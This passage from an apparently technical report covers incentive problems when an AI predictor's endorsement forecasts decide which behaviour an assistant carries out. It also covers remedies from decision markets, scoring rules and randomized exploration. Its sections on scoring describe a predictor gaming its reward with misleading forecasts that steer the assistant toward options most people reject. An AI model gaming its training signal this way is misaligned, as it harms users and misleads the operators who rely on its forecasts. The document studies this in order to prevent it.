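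A system that has settled on the best option can also show all of these signs. To tell the difference, the operator needs outcomes for options the system would not have chosen.

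## Rewarding accuracy when forecasts decide the choice

Unintentional forecasting errors can, on their own, cause the optimizer's curse or keep an assistant from ever trying the better option. A different problem can arise when training rewards a predictor for accuracy and its forecasts also determine which behavior the panel judges. Misleading forecasts can then earn more reward than honest ones, even if the predictor knows exactly how many people would endorse each option.

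### A Brier score that favors a rejected behavior

Suppose a randomly chosen panel member would endorse option A with probability 0.6 and option B with probability 0.05. The predictor estimates both probabilities correctly. One panel member judges the chosen option, and the predictor's reward is 1 minus the squared error of its forecast for that option.

| Forecasts | For A | For B | Chosen | Expected reward |
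|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.60 | 0.05 | A | 0.76 |
| Misleading | 0 | 0.05 | B | 0.95 |

The predictor isn't penalized for its false forecast about A, because nobody judges A. It receives a higher reward by getting the assistant to do something that 95 percent of people reject.

The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that reporting the true probability gives the best expected score. That guarantee assumes the forecast doesn't affect what happens. As shown earlier, the expected squared error is the forecast's own error, (*f* − *e*)², plus the disagreement among people, *e*(1 − *e*). The predictor can reduce only the first part if the choice is fixed, but if its forecasts decide the choice, it can also reduce the second by steering the choice toward an option with less disagreement. The logarithmic score has the same flaw. Its expected value here is −0.67 for the honest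 forecasts and −0.20 for the misleading ones.

A record of only the chosen options would look excellent. B's forecast and endorsement are both 5 percent, so the shortfall is zero and the predictor is calibrated for the option with the highest forecast, but regret is 55 points.

How much harm this does depends on which options are listed. Disagreement is greatest at 50 percent endorsement, so the reward favors options far from 50 percent in either direction. If the best option has 72 percent endorsement, another option earns more only if its endorsement is above 72 or below 28 percent. In the overdue-bill example, nearly all options lie between 40 and 80 percent, so the reward would usually favor popular ones. The danger arises when the list includes an option almost everyone rejects, such as ignoring the bill.

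Scoring the forecast against a large panel's measured endorsement removes the disagreement term, but a similar incentive remains if the predictor is more certain about some options than others. Suppose it expects 72 percent endorsement for negotiating a discount, with a standard deviation of 6 points, and 67 percent for showing the payment and waiting, with a standard deviation of 3. The expected squared error is 36 squared points if the assistant negotiates and 9 if it waits. Forecasting 60 percent for negotiating would make the assistant wait, which would improve the predictor's expected score but lower expected endorsement by 5 points. This version of the incentive is more likely to matter in practice, because it pushes the system toward familiar behaviors even when every option is fairly popular.

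### Decision markets

Economists and computer scientists found this problem in markets designed to guide decisions. In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed *decision markets*, in which traders forecast the result of each possible action. The decision maker takes the action with the best forecast result, pays traders according to that action's actual result, and voids trades on the other actions.

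Othman and Sandholm pointed out in 2010 that paying forecasters for accuracy doesn't reward honesty when their forecasts decide the choice. In *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) illustrate the objection with a company that uses a prediction market to choose between investing in solar and wind energy. The market pays each trader for improving on the previous forecast, and the last trader disagrees with the market only about solar.

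| | Chance of profit from solar | Chance of profit from wind |
|---|---|---|
| Market's current forecast | 2/3 | 2/5 |
| Last trader's belief | 1/3 | 2/5 |

If the trader reports honestly, the company chooses wind. The trader hasn't improved the forecast for wind, so the expected payment is zero. If the trader instead claims that wind has no chance of making a profit, the company chooses solar. The trader has improved the forecast for solar, so the expected payment is 2/9. The company then has a one-in-three chance of profit instead of two in five.

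Hanson's post *Decision Selection Bias* describes a separate weakness of these markets, which arises when the decision maker uses information that traders lack. Even honest forecasts of what will happen if the company takes an action can then differ from what the action would cause. This problem resembles the human veto described earlier and doesn't depend on how the market pays traders.

Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market can strictly reward honesty about every option only if every option has some chance of being chosen. Their proof considers two experts whose beliefs differ only about an option that will certainly not be chosen. Any given report earns both experts the same expected payment, so the same report is best for both, but it can't match both sets of beliefs. There are exceptions with a single expert, but Chen and colleagues think they are unlikely to be useful. Even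 then, for any forecast that rules out an option, an almost identical forecast must leave every option some chance.

A system that always takes the top-ranked option can therefore get only a weaker guarantee, called *quasi-strict properness*. The predictor scores highest when the system chooses the best option and the forecast for that option is honest. Misreporting the other options can't raise its score, though getting them somewhat wrong doesn't lower it.

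*Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) lists another solution, which is to score forecasts against outcomes that don't depend on the decision. This is easier with endorsement than with profit, because a panel can judge a behavior from a description. If people judge every option in a pilot, the predictor can't avoid a bad score by influencing which option is chosen, but this requires many more judgments.

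### Which training methods create the incentive

Over many rounds, the predictor's expected reward is

sum over options of (probability that the option is chosen) × [1 − (*f* − *e*)² − *e*(1 − *e*)].

Training can raise this sum by making forecasts more accurate or by changing which options the system chooses.

Reinforcement learning that credits a whole set of forecasts can do both. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) samples several answers from a model and trains it to make the better-scoring ones more likely, as in the daily loop described earlier. Suppose an operator uses this method for A and B. Each answer contains forecasts for both options, and the assistant acts on each answer in a separate but similar case. If half the answers are honest and half are misleading, the honest ones score about 0.10 below the group's average, so training makes them rarer. This can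 happen without the model planning it, as long as the model occasionally produces a misleading answer by chance.

An update that treats the chosen option as fixed moves that option's forecast toward the outcome, like the updates in the previous section. It ignores how the forecasts affected the choice, so it doesn't directly reward steering. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) shows that, under suitable assumptions, such training leads to forecasts that match the outcomes they bring about, rather than to the forecasts with the highest possible score. The assistant can still get stuck on a worse option through the ordinary learning bias described earlier.

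An operator who prefers reinforcement learning can separate choosing an option from rewarding forecasts. After the system chooses an option, the model makes several new forecasts for that option alone, and the operator scores them all against the same verdict. Because the new forecasts can't change the choice, an honest forecast has the highest expected reward.

The incentive can also return indirectly, because other kinds of selection can have the same effect as reinforcement learning, as Hudson (2024) points out in *Joint Scoring Rules*. For example, an operator might train five predictors with fixed-choice updates, use each for a month, and keep the one with the best Brier score. That comparison favors any predictor whose forecasts happen to steer the assistant toward predictable behaviors. Hudson also warns about models that search for high-scoring forecasts and models that learn from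 past events but then start to influence new ones.

Hudson tested the direct route in a small simulation with eight actions and eight possible outcomes, where training deliberately included the effect of each forecast on the choice. The model became more accurate about the actions that were chosen, but its average accuracy across all actions fell sharply after an early rise, and the benefit to the simulated user stopped growing. The errors reinforced themselves because the worse the forecast for an action was, the more training discouraged choosing that action. The simulation shows that this mechanism works when training can fully exploit it, but a language model learning from a few hundred noisy verdicts might find it much more slowly.

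### Paying for approval

The simplest remedy is to reward the predictor according to how much people like the chosen option. A fixed reward for each approval gives the predictor a reason to recommend the best option but no reason to forecast that option's endorsement accurately.

In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer show how to get both by selling the adviser shares in the outcome at rising prices. For endorsement, each share could pay $1 if a randomly chosen panel member approves. The first share costs 1 cent, the second 2 cents, and so on up to $1. An adviser who expects 60 percent endorsement buys shares until the price reaches 60 cents, which reveals the forecast. The expected profit is $17.70 if the assistant carries out A and 10 cents if it carries out B, so the adviser also wants the assistant to choose A.

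With very small shares, the profit is proportional to a score that Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, derive for choosing the option with the highest expected value:

score = 2*fy* − *f*².

Here *y* is 1 for approval and 0 for disapproval. Because *y*² = *y*, the score equals *y* − (*f* − *y*)². The operator therefore applies the ordinary squared-error penalty and adds one point for each approval. An honest forecast earns *e*² on average, which is 0.36 for A and 0.0025 for B.

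The operator can also replace *y* with the share of a panel that approves. The expected score then depends only on the endorsement the predictor expects, not on how certain it is. In the earlier example, an honest forecast scores 0.52 if the assistant negotiates and 0.45 if it waits, so the predictor no longer gains by steering toward the familiar option.

With this remedy, the operator loses other information. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that if a score always rewards the best recommendation, it can strictly reward the adviser for reporting only the expected value of that option's outcome. The operator can't use such a score to find out how uncertain the forecast is, although shrinkage depends on that uncertainty. Forecasts for the other options can also be wrong, as long as they stay below the top one.

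The predictor's reward now also depends on approval. Hudson notes that rewarding outcomes can fail when those outcomes change what the decision maker wants or can honestly report. For example, if the predictor also writes the explanation that the panel reads, training would favor explanations that win approval, whether or not they are accurate.

### Adding a reward for accuracy

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, combine the two kinds of reward:

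reward = value of the outcome + Δ × accuracy score.

Both parts range from 0 to 1. Δ must be smaller than the difference in expected value between any two options, so that even a perfect accuracy score can't make up for choosing a worse option. Once the best option is chosen, the accuracy score rewards an honest forecast for it.

This can elicit more than an expected value. For example, the accuracy score could assess a forecast of the whole range of likely panel results, which would show how uncertain the predictor is. Oesterheld and Conitzer's limit doesn't apply because Boeken and colleagues assume that the operator knows a minimum gap between options. But ten ways to handle a bill will often include two with nearly equal endorsement. If the operator can guarantee a gap of only 1 point, the weight on accuracy must be below 0.01. A forecast that is wrong by 10 points would then lower the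 predictor's reward by less than 0.0001, which noise in the verdicts would easily hide.

The gap isn't necessary when the accuracy score is the squared error for one yes-or-no verdict. With a weight *w* on accuracy, an honest forecast earns

*e* + *w*[1 − *e*(1 − *e*)]

on average. This never falls as endorsement rises, provided *w* is at most 1. Chen and Kash's score uses a weight of exactly 1, apart from a constant. For an operator who only needs the expected endorsement of the chosen option, their score is therefore simpler and gives a stronger reward for accuracy.

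Boeken and colleagues also propose rewarding only the forecast's own error, without paying for approval. The operator estimates how much of the squared error comes from chance and subtracts it. If *p* is the share of *m* panel members who approve, the estimated error is

(*p* − *f*)² − *p*(1 − *p*)/(*m* − 1).

If 320 of 500 people approve after a forecast of 70 percent, the squared error is 0.0036, and subtracting the estimated sampling variance of 0.0005 leaves 0.0031. The method needs at least two verdicts on the same option. It removes the incentive to choose options on which people agree, but not the incentive to avoid options whose endorsement is hard to predict. If a predictor's forecast is less certain for negotiating than for waiting, its expected error is still larger for negotiating.

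### Competing predictors

Hudson's remedy is to score two or more predictors against each other. Each predictor's reward is its own accuracy score minus the average score of its rivals, so the rewards add up to zero. If the chosen option is easy to predict, every predictor scores well and none gains an advantage.

In the example with A and B, two honest predictors each earn zero. Suppose the first switches to the misleading forecasts of 0 for A and 0.05 for B. If the system judges each option by the higher of its two forecasts, A still ranks first. The first predictor's score on A drops by 0.36, so its reward is −0.36. If both predictors mislead, the assistant chooses B and both earn zero, but either could gain 0.36 by reporting the truth about A.

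Hudson proves that, if all the predictors know the true probabilities, then in every stable outcome the best option is chosen and the predictors forecast its endorsement correctly. The scoring rule doesn't need to specify which outcomes are good. Among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones can guarantee this result. The reward has to be the difference between predictors' scores, not a prize for the best forecaster. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) cites work showing that winner-take-all prizes push forecasts toward extremes.

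The simulation supported the theory. Models trained with zero-sum rewards kept becoming more accurate and more useful. Hudson also retrained models that had already learned to steer the choice, using two slightly different predictions from the same model as the competitors. This removed the steering faster and more completely than an update that treated the choice as fixed.

Real predictors don't all have the same information, and this weakens the guarantee. Suppose two predictors are equally well informed about waiting, but their errors for negotiating have standard deviations of 3 points for the first and 6 for the second. If the assistant negotiates, the first predictor expects to win by 27 squared points. It could inflate its forecast for negotiating by up to about 5 points to get that option chosen and still expect to win. Oesterheld and Conitzer's results for several experts are similar.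 If one expert's private information could support any belief, whatever the others report, only rewards equivalent to shares keep that expert honest. Hudson's two predictions differed slightly without causing dishonesty, but they came from a single model.

Using the highest forecast for each option also makes the optimizer's curse worse. With ten options and two predictors whose errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 6 points, the top forecast would be about 7.4 points too high on average, compared with 5.5 for a single predictor. Averaging the two forecasts for each option would reduce this error to 3.1 points. Hudson proves that averaging also preserves the incentive for honesty when there are exactly two predictors, so averaging is the better choice for endorsement.

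Forecasts for the unchosen options remain only weakly constrained. Hudson describes a rule that would strictly reward honesty about all of them. If the predictors disagree about any option, the system chooses one they disagree about. But real predictors nearly always disagree a little about every option, so this rule would choose more or less at random, regardless of how many people would endorse the result.

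## Choosing at random some of the time

An operator can observe the outcomes of lower-ranked options by occasionally choosing the assistant's behavior at random. If every option has a known chance of being drawn, the few lower-ranked options that the assistant carries out can represent the rest. The operator can then score and train the predictor on all kinds of options, but some users get a behavior with a lower forecast.

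### The procedure

1. The predictor forecasts the endorsement of every option.
2. The system gives each option a probability above zero, with the probabilities adding up to 1.
3. The system records the probabilities, draws one option and carries it out.
4. At resolution, the panel judges that option.
5. The operator divides the outcome by the option's recorded probability.

The last step is *inverse-probability weighting*, which requires the probabilities to be final before the draw. If someone can reject a draw and try again, the recorded probabilities are wrong.

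The simplest way to set the probabilities is called *epsilon-greedy*. For the overdue bill, the assistant could choose the top-ranked option in 95 percent of rounds and pick from all ten options with equal probability in the other 5 percent. Each lower-ranked option then has a probability of 0.5 percent, so its outcome has a weight of 200. The top-ranked option has a probability of 95.5 percent and a weight of about 1.05.

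Endorsement averages 69.8 percent for top-ranked options and 60 percent for options drawn at random. Drawing at random in 5 percent of rounds therefore lowers average endorsement by 0.05 × 9.8, or about half a percentage point.

### Why the weighted average is right

Let *y*ᵢ be the endorsement that option *i* would receive if the assistant carried it out, and *p*ᵢ its probability. Its weighted outcome is *y*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ if the draw picks it and 0 if not. Over many possible draws,

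average weighted outcome = *p*ᵢ × (*y*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ) + (1 − *p*ᵢ) × 0 = *y*ᵢ.

For example, an option with 50 percent endorsement and a 0.5 percent chance of being drawn contributes 0 in 199 draws out of 200 and 10,000 in the other, for an average of 50. Every option's average contribution likewise equals its endorsement, so adding up the weighted outcomes and dividing by ten gives, on average over the draws, the mean endorsement of all ten options.

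The proof doesn't depend on a model of what people endorse. Bastani and colleagues showed how evaluation with a model can fail, and they call inverse-probability weighting on held-out randomized data the gold standard.

The proof also works if *y*ᵢ is replaced by anything calculated from the outcome. With the squared error (*f*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)², the operator gets the predictor's accuracy across all options. To evaluate a new predictor, the operator keeps the rounds in which the draw picked the option that the new predictor ranks first, adds up their weighted outcomes, and divides the sum by the total number of rounds.

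An operator can use the same record to evaluate any number of new predictors. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes a Microsoft system that reuses records this way, and calculates that the margin of error grows only with the logarithm of the number of decision rules compared. But an operator who picks the predictor with the highest estimate faces the optimizer's curse again, and should estimate that predictor's endorsement from rounds not used in the comparison.

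### Weights in scoring and training

The weights also remove the reward for steering the choice. Chen and colleagues proved that strict honesty generally requires every option to have some chance of being chosen. They compare the decision maker to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question per exam. Students will neglect any question that is unlikely to be graded. If every question might be graded, and the assistant divides the graded question's score by its chance of being picked, the expected grade is the same as if the assistant had graded everything.

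In the earlier example, people endorse option A with probability 0.6 and option B with probability 0.05. Suppose the assistant chooses between them at random in 5 percent of rounds. It then carries out the option ranked second with probability 2.5 percent, so that option's score gets a weight of 40. With weighted scores, honest forecasts earn 0.76 + 0.95 = 1.71 on average. Forecasting zero for A earns only 0.40 + 0.95 = 1.35, because the false forecast now lowers the predictor's score in the rare rounds when the assistant carries out A.

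In training, the operator multiplies each case's error by its weight, so that a simple model fits all the options rather than mainly the winners. But a single case with a weight of 200 can move a language model's forecasts too far. With epsilon-greedy, the operator can instead train only on the rounds with a random draw, where every option has the same chance of being chosen, so the cases need no weights, but this leaves out 95 percent of the outcomes.

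Random choice also keeps the loss from being permanent in the earlier example where A had 70 percent endorsement, B had 74, and B's forecast was stuck at 66. The assistant would try B about once every 40 rounds. Two trials would raise B's forecast to 72 percent, so the assistant would switch to B after about 80 rounds on average. From then on, occasionally trying A would lower endorsement by an average of only 0.1 points per round.

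Nie and colleagues prove that the downward bias in an option's plain average, described earlier, also occurs under epsilon-greedy. The weights correct this bias even if the probabilities change from round to round. According to *Off-Policy Evaluation via Adaptive Weighting with Data from Contextual Bandits* (2021), estimates that combine the weights with a model are also right on average if the model uses only data from earlier rounds.

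### Reducing the variance

The weighted average is correct on average over many repetitions, but any one estimate can be far off. Suppose the operator wants the average endorsement of all ten options. A round that uses the top-ranked option contributes about 7 points to the estimate, and a round that uses a lower-ranked option contributes nearly 1,200. The estimate depends heavily on how many rounds happen to use a lower-ranked option.

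*Double Clipping* (Lichtenberg, Buchholz and colleagues, 2023) notes that too much randomness makes the service worse for users, while too little makes the estimates unreliable. The right balance depends on the stakes. Agarwal and colleagues report that the news site MSN chose articles at random 33 percent of the time, and one section of its homepage still got over 25 percent more clicks than with the editors' ordering. For the overdue bill, choosing at random that often would lower endorsement by more than 3 points.

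#### Doubly robust estimation

*Doubly robust estimation* starts from the forecasts and uses the weights only to correct their errors. For a round with *n* options, in which the draw picked an option with probability *p*,

estimate = average forecast + (outcome − forecast for the chosen option)/(*n* × *p*).

Suppose the ten forecasts average 60 percent, and the draw picks an option that was forecast at 56 percent and gets 59. The correction is 3 × 200/10 = 60 points, which brings the estimate to 120. That correction is still large, but plain weighting would have given 1,180 for the same round.

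The estimate is called doubly robust because it is right on average if either the forecasts or the probabilities are correct (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015, *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*). An operator who recorded the probabilities has the correct ones, so poor forecasts add variance but no bias.

The forecasts must not depend on the outcomes that correct them. Forecasts logged before the draw meet this requirement, unlike those made by a predictor after it has trained on those outcomes. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) adds that the decision rule under evaluation must be independent of the data.

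#### Capped weights

An operator can also limit the size of the weights. *Doubly robust off-policy evaluation with shrinkage* (2019) notes that even doubly robust estimates can vary a lot when weights are large, and that limiting the weights can reduce total error despite adding bias. Lichtenberg and colleagues prove that with plain weighting, this bias is always downward when outcomes can't be negative.

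The table compares the methods for the overdue bill. The true average is 60 percent, the draw is random in 5 percent of rounds, and panels measure endorsement exactly.

| Method | Average estimate | Rounds for a standard error of 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of the rounds with a random draw | 60% | 320 |
| Weighted outcomes | 60% | 15,000 |
| Weighted outcomes, weights capped at 50 | 20% | 900 |
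| Doubly robust | 60% | 150 |
| Doubly robust, weights capped at 50 | 59.6% | 12 |

The cap badly biases the plain weighted estimate because each lower-ranked option counts only a quarter as much as it should. With doubly robust estimation, the cap reduces only the corrections to the forecasts, so the bias is small as long as the forecasts are accurate on average. If the forecasts for lower-ranked options were all 10 points too high, the capped doubly robust estimate would be nearly 7 points too high.

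Lichtenberg and colleagues suggest also raising the smallest weights to offset the downward bias. This reduced the total error in a simulation with eight actions and 300 rounds, but they had no method for choosing the limits.

Capping is riskier when scoring a predictor. Squared errors can't be negative, so a cap makes the predictor look more accurate than it is. In the example, the typical error across all options would appear to be 3.7 points instead of 6. A cap can also restore the reward for steering. With options A and B, capping the weight at 10 instead of 40 would give honest forecasts an average score of 1.00 and misleading forecasts an average of 1.05.

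#### Randomizing near-ties

A uniform draw mostly picks options that no sensible predictor would rank first. Suppose a new predictor disagrees with the old one about the best option in 200 of 1,000 rounds. If each of the new predictor's choices in those rounds had a 0.5 percent chance of being drawn, the log should contain the outcome of only about one of them.

The operator can learn more by randomizing in just the rounds where the top forecasts are close. In the ten-option example, the top two are within 2 points of each other in about 27 percent of rounds. Tossing a coin between them in those rounds would lower endorsement by less than 0.1 points on average. The AI would carry out the runner-up in about one round in seven, and each of those rounds would have a weight of only 2.

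Statisticians use a similar *tie-breaker design* for scholarships and customer loyalty programs. The highest-ranked people always get the benefit, the lowest-ranked never do, and a lottery decides for those in between. *Optimizing the tie-breaker regression discontinuity design* (Owen and Varian, 2018) shows for a simple model that a larger lottery gives more precise estimates but less short-term value. *Kernel regression analysis of tie-breaker designs* (2021) finds that the variance can differ between designs by a factor of up to four.

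Randomizing only between near-ties produces no data on options far down the list. If the assistant tossed a coin only when forecasts were within 2 points, it would never choose B, forecast at 66 percent, over A, at 70, and so would never discover it even if B were better. An operator could combine the two methods by often tossing a coin between close options and rarely drawing from the whole list.

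### Separating selection from other errors

Random draws let the operator measure how much of the shortfall comes from selection. The operator averages forecast minus endorsement over the rounds with a uniform random draw, then does the same for the rounds in which the assistant took the top-ranked option. The difference between the two averages is the selection effect.

| What is wrong | Gap for randomly drawn options | Gap for top-ranked options | Difference |
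|---|---|---|---|
| Selection only | 0 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Every forecast is also 5 points too high | 5.0 | 10.5 | 5.5 |
| Every forecast is also 5.5 points too low | −5.5 | 0 | 5.5 |

The last row is the earlier case in which no shortfall appears in a log of top-ranked options alone. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the optimizer's curse, because some other causes affect popular options differently. Fading novelty and uneven response rates, both described earlier, would each change the difference by about a point.

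The random group should include the rounds in which the draw picked the top-ranked option. Without them, the group would contain only lower-ranked options, which people endorse about 0.6 points more than forecast on average.

The operator also has to keep the two groups separate. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson suggests that organizations using decision markets randomly reject about 5 percent of the changes they would otherwise adopt. A critical essay, *futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*, replies that this barely helps if traders still forecast the results of all decisions together, since about 95 percent of the distortion remains. An auditor who pooled all the rounds for the overdue bill would have the same problem. The gap would be 5.3 points instead of 5.5, and the auditor could not identify its cause from that figure.

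The next table shows how many rounds the operator needs for the 5.5-point difference to equal two standard errors, with panels of 100 people.

| Share of rounds with a random draw | Endorsement lost per round, in points | Weight of a lower-ranked option | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | 1,000 | 780 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 200 | 160 |
| 20% | 2.0 | 50 | 47 |

In each case, the operator needs eight or nine random draws, so the total loss of endorsement is about the same. A smaller share of random choices only spreads the loss over a longer time. With so few draws, the operator should again use a stricter threshold than two standard errors.

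### The objection to trying less-endorsed behaviors

Expected endorsement falls by half a point on average, but by nearly 10 points for users whose option is chosen at random. If the list includes ignoring the bill, which almost everyone rejects, about 50 users in 10,000 requests would have their bill ignored. Those users gain little from a better predictor later, and they may never have agreed to take part in an experiment.

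*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares exploration by deployed systems to releasing an untested system, and says that justifying such risks is itself an ethical dilemma. One of its examples is the Uber test vehicle that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Chen and colleagues also concede that a decision maker who has learned that an action is undesirable must still risk taking it, and that others may not believe the decision maker will.

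An assistant that never experiments can also harm users, as the A and B example shows. The case for random choice is strongest when the request is common and all the options are reasonable.

It is unclear how much people object to randomization itself. *Strengthening research preparedness for crises*, a study of Norwegian government agencies, cites surveys in which many people would rather give everyone the worse of two programs than assign the two at random, but notes that other researchers doubt how widely this applies. Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, reanalyzed seven scenarios from a paper that had reported such an aversion and found none after correcting a statistical problem. In their own research, people disliked a company's experiment no more than they disliked the worst condition in it. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that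 experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, defend the original finding, noting that even a team critical of it had reproduced it in a direct replication.

If people judge an experiment by its worst condition, one terrible option could make the whole practice of choosing at random unacceptable. The operator can find out by giving a panel the list of options and their probabilities and asking it to reflect on the random draw as a behavior in its own right.

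### Restricting the draw

The obvious safeguard is to draw only from acceptable options. If the assistant excludes every option with a forecast below 60 percent, five options remain in the typical list. Drawing at random in 5 percent of rounds then loses about a quarter of a point instead of half a point, and the largest weight falls from 200 to 100.

However, the true endorsement of the excluded options remains unknown. A cutoff based on the forecast keeps the operator from finding the errors that matter most. In the earlier example of two countries with identical logs, the predictor in country B forecast 58 percent endorsement for asking whether the user disputes the bill, when true endorsement was 85 percent. A cutoff at 60 percent would keep that option out of every draw. A better rule would ignore the forecast and exclude, for example, anything irreversible or any payment that the user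 hasn't authorized.

Hanson's proposal suggests another safeguard. He argues that withholding a planned change at random is much less burdensome than imposing an unplanned one. When the top-ranked option is to pay at once, the assistant could occasionally show the payment and wait instead. This would provide data on the outcomes of cautious behaviors, but not of bolder ones that the predictor underrates.

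Weighting can't fill the gap left by excluded options. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, show that the weighted estimate in effect counts their outcomes as zero. If a new predictor would choose excluded options in 20 percent of rounds and they would get 70 percent endorsement, the estimate for that predictor is 14 points too low. Sachdeva and colleagues compare three remedies:

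- forbid the new predictor to choose options that had no chance;
- fill in estimated outcomes for those options;
- consider only predictors that rarely choose them.

They found the third particularly effective. It lets the operator safely evaluate modest changes to the predictor, but it rules out a predictor whose main advantage is recognizing good options among the excluded ones.

### Asking panels about untried behaviors

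A panel can supply the estimates for the second remedy by judging descriptions of behaviors that the assistant didn't carry out. Users don't have to experience these behaviors, so each option can have a high chance of being drawn. For each request, the operator could pick one of the nine unchosen options at random for the panel to judge. Its weight would be 9 instead of 200, though the panel would have twice as much to judge.

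These verdicts measure something different from endorsement of a behavior that happened. A panel that reviews an actual payment can learn that the payment overdrew the account or that the biller waived the late fee. The writer of a description can only say what might follow, and chooses which possibilities to mention. Users who have lived with a behavior may also have gotten used to it or found an annoyance that nobody foresaw.

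When the assistant carries out a behavior, the operator can have a random half of the panel judge the description written beforehand and the other half judge the full account of what happened. If descriptions get 3 points more endorsement on average, the operator can subtract 3 points from the verdicts on untried behaviors. This assumes that the difference is the same for untried behaviors. That assumption is weakest for the options that the operator excluded as too risky, since their consequences are the hardest to describe.

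Doubly robust estimation can combine both kinds of evidence. It starts from the verdicts on descriptions instead of the forecasts, then corrects them with weighted outcomes from the draw. On average, the correction removes any error in the descriptions for options in the draw. The error remains for excluded options, so the operator should report those estimates separately.

### What to record

Agarwal and colleagues built their system partly because logging errors had spoiled earlier projects. Sometimes another process updated the stored inputs after the decision. On MSN, editors could override the system's choice, and a typical log would then contain only the editors' article, with the wrong probability recorded for it. A human reviewer should therefore veto options before the draw, so that the recorded probabilities are correct.

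Timing can add another bias if some outcomes arrive sooner than others. Agarwal and colleagues therefore wait the same length of time for every outcome before using it. Their system counts missing feedback as zero, which makes sense for clicks, but for endorsement it would count everyone who didn't answer as disapproving.

| What to record | When | Why the operator needs it |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the request and all the predictor's inputs | Before the draw | Later updates can change the stored inputs |
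| Every option, its forecast and the predictor's version | Before the draw | To calculate errors and rank the options again |
| Excluded or vetoed options, with reasons | Before the draw | To know which options had no chance |
| The probability of every remaining option | Before the draw | To calculate the weights |
| The random number, and whether the draw was uniform or took the top-ranked option | At the draw | To check the draw and separate the two groups |
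| The option drawn and the behavior carried out | When the assistant acts | To find overrides and failures |
| The group, the process of reflection and the planned date of resolution | Before the draw | To keep the forecast and the outcome comparable |
| What the panel saw, and whether the behavior had happened | At resolution | To separate verdicts on descriptions from verdicts on events |
| The numbers of people invited, responding and approving | At resolution | To calculate endorsement and the effect of missing verdicts |
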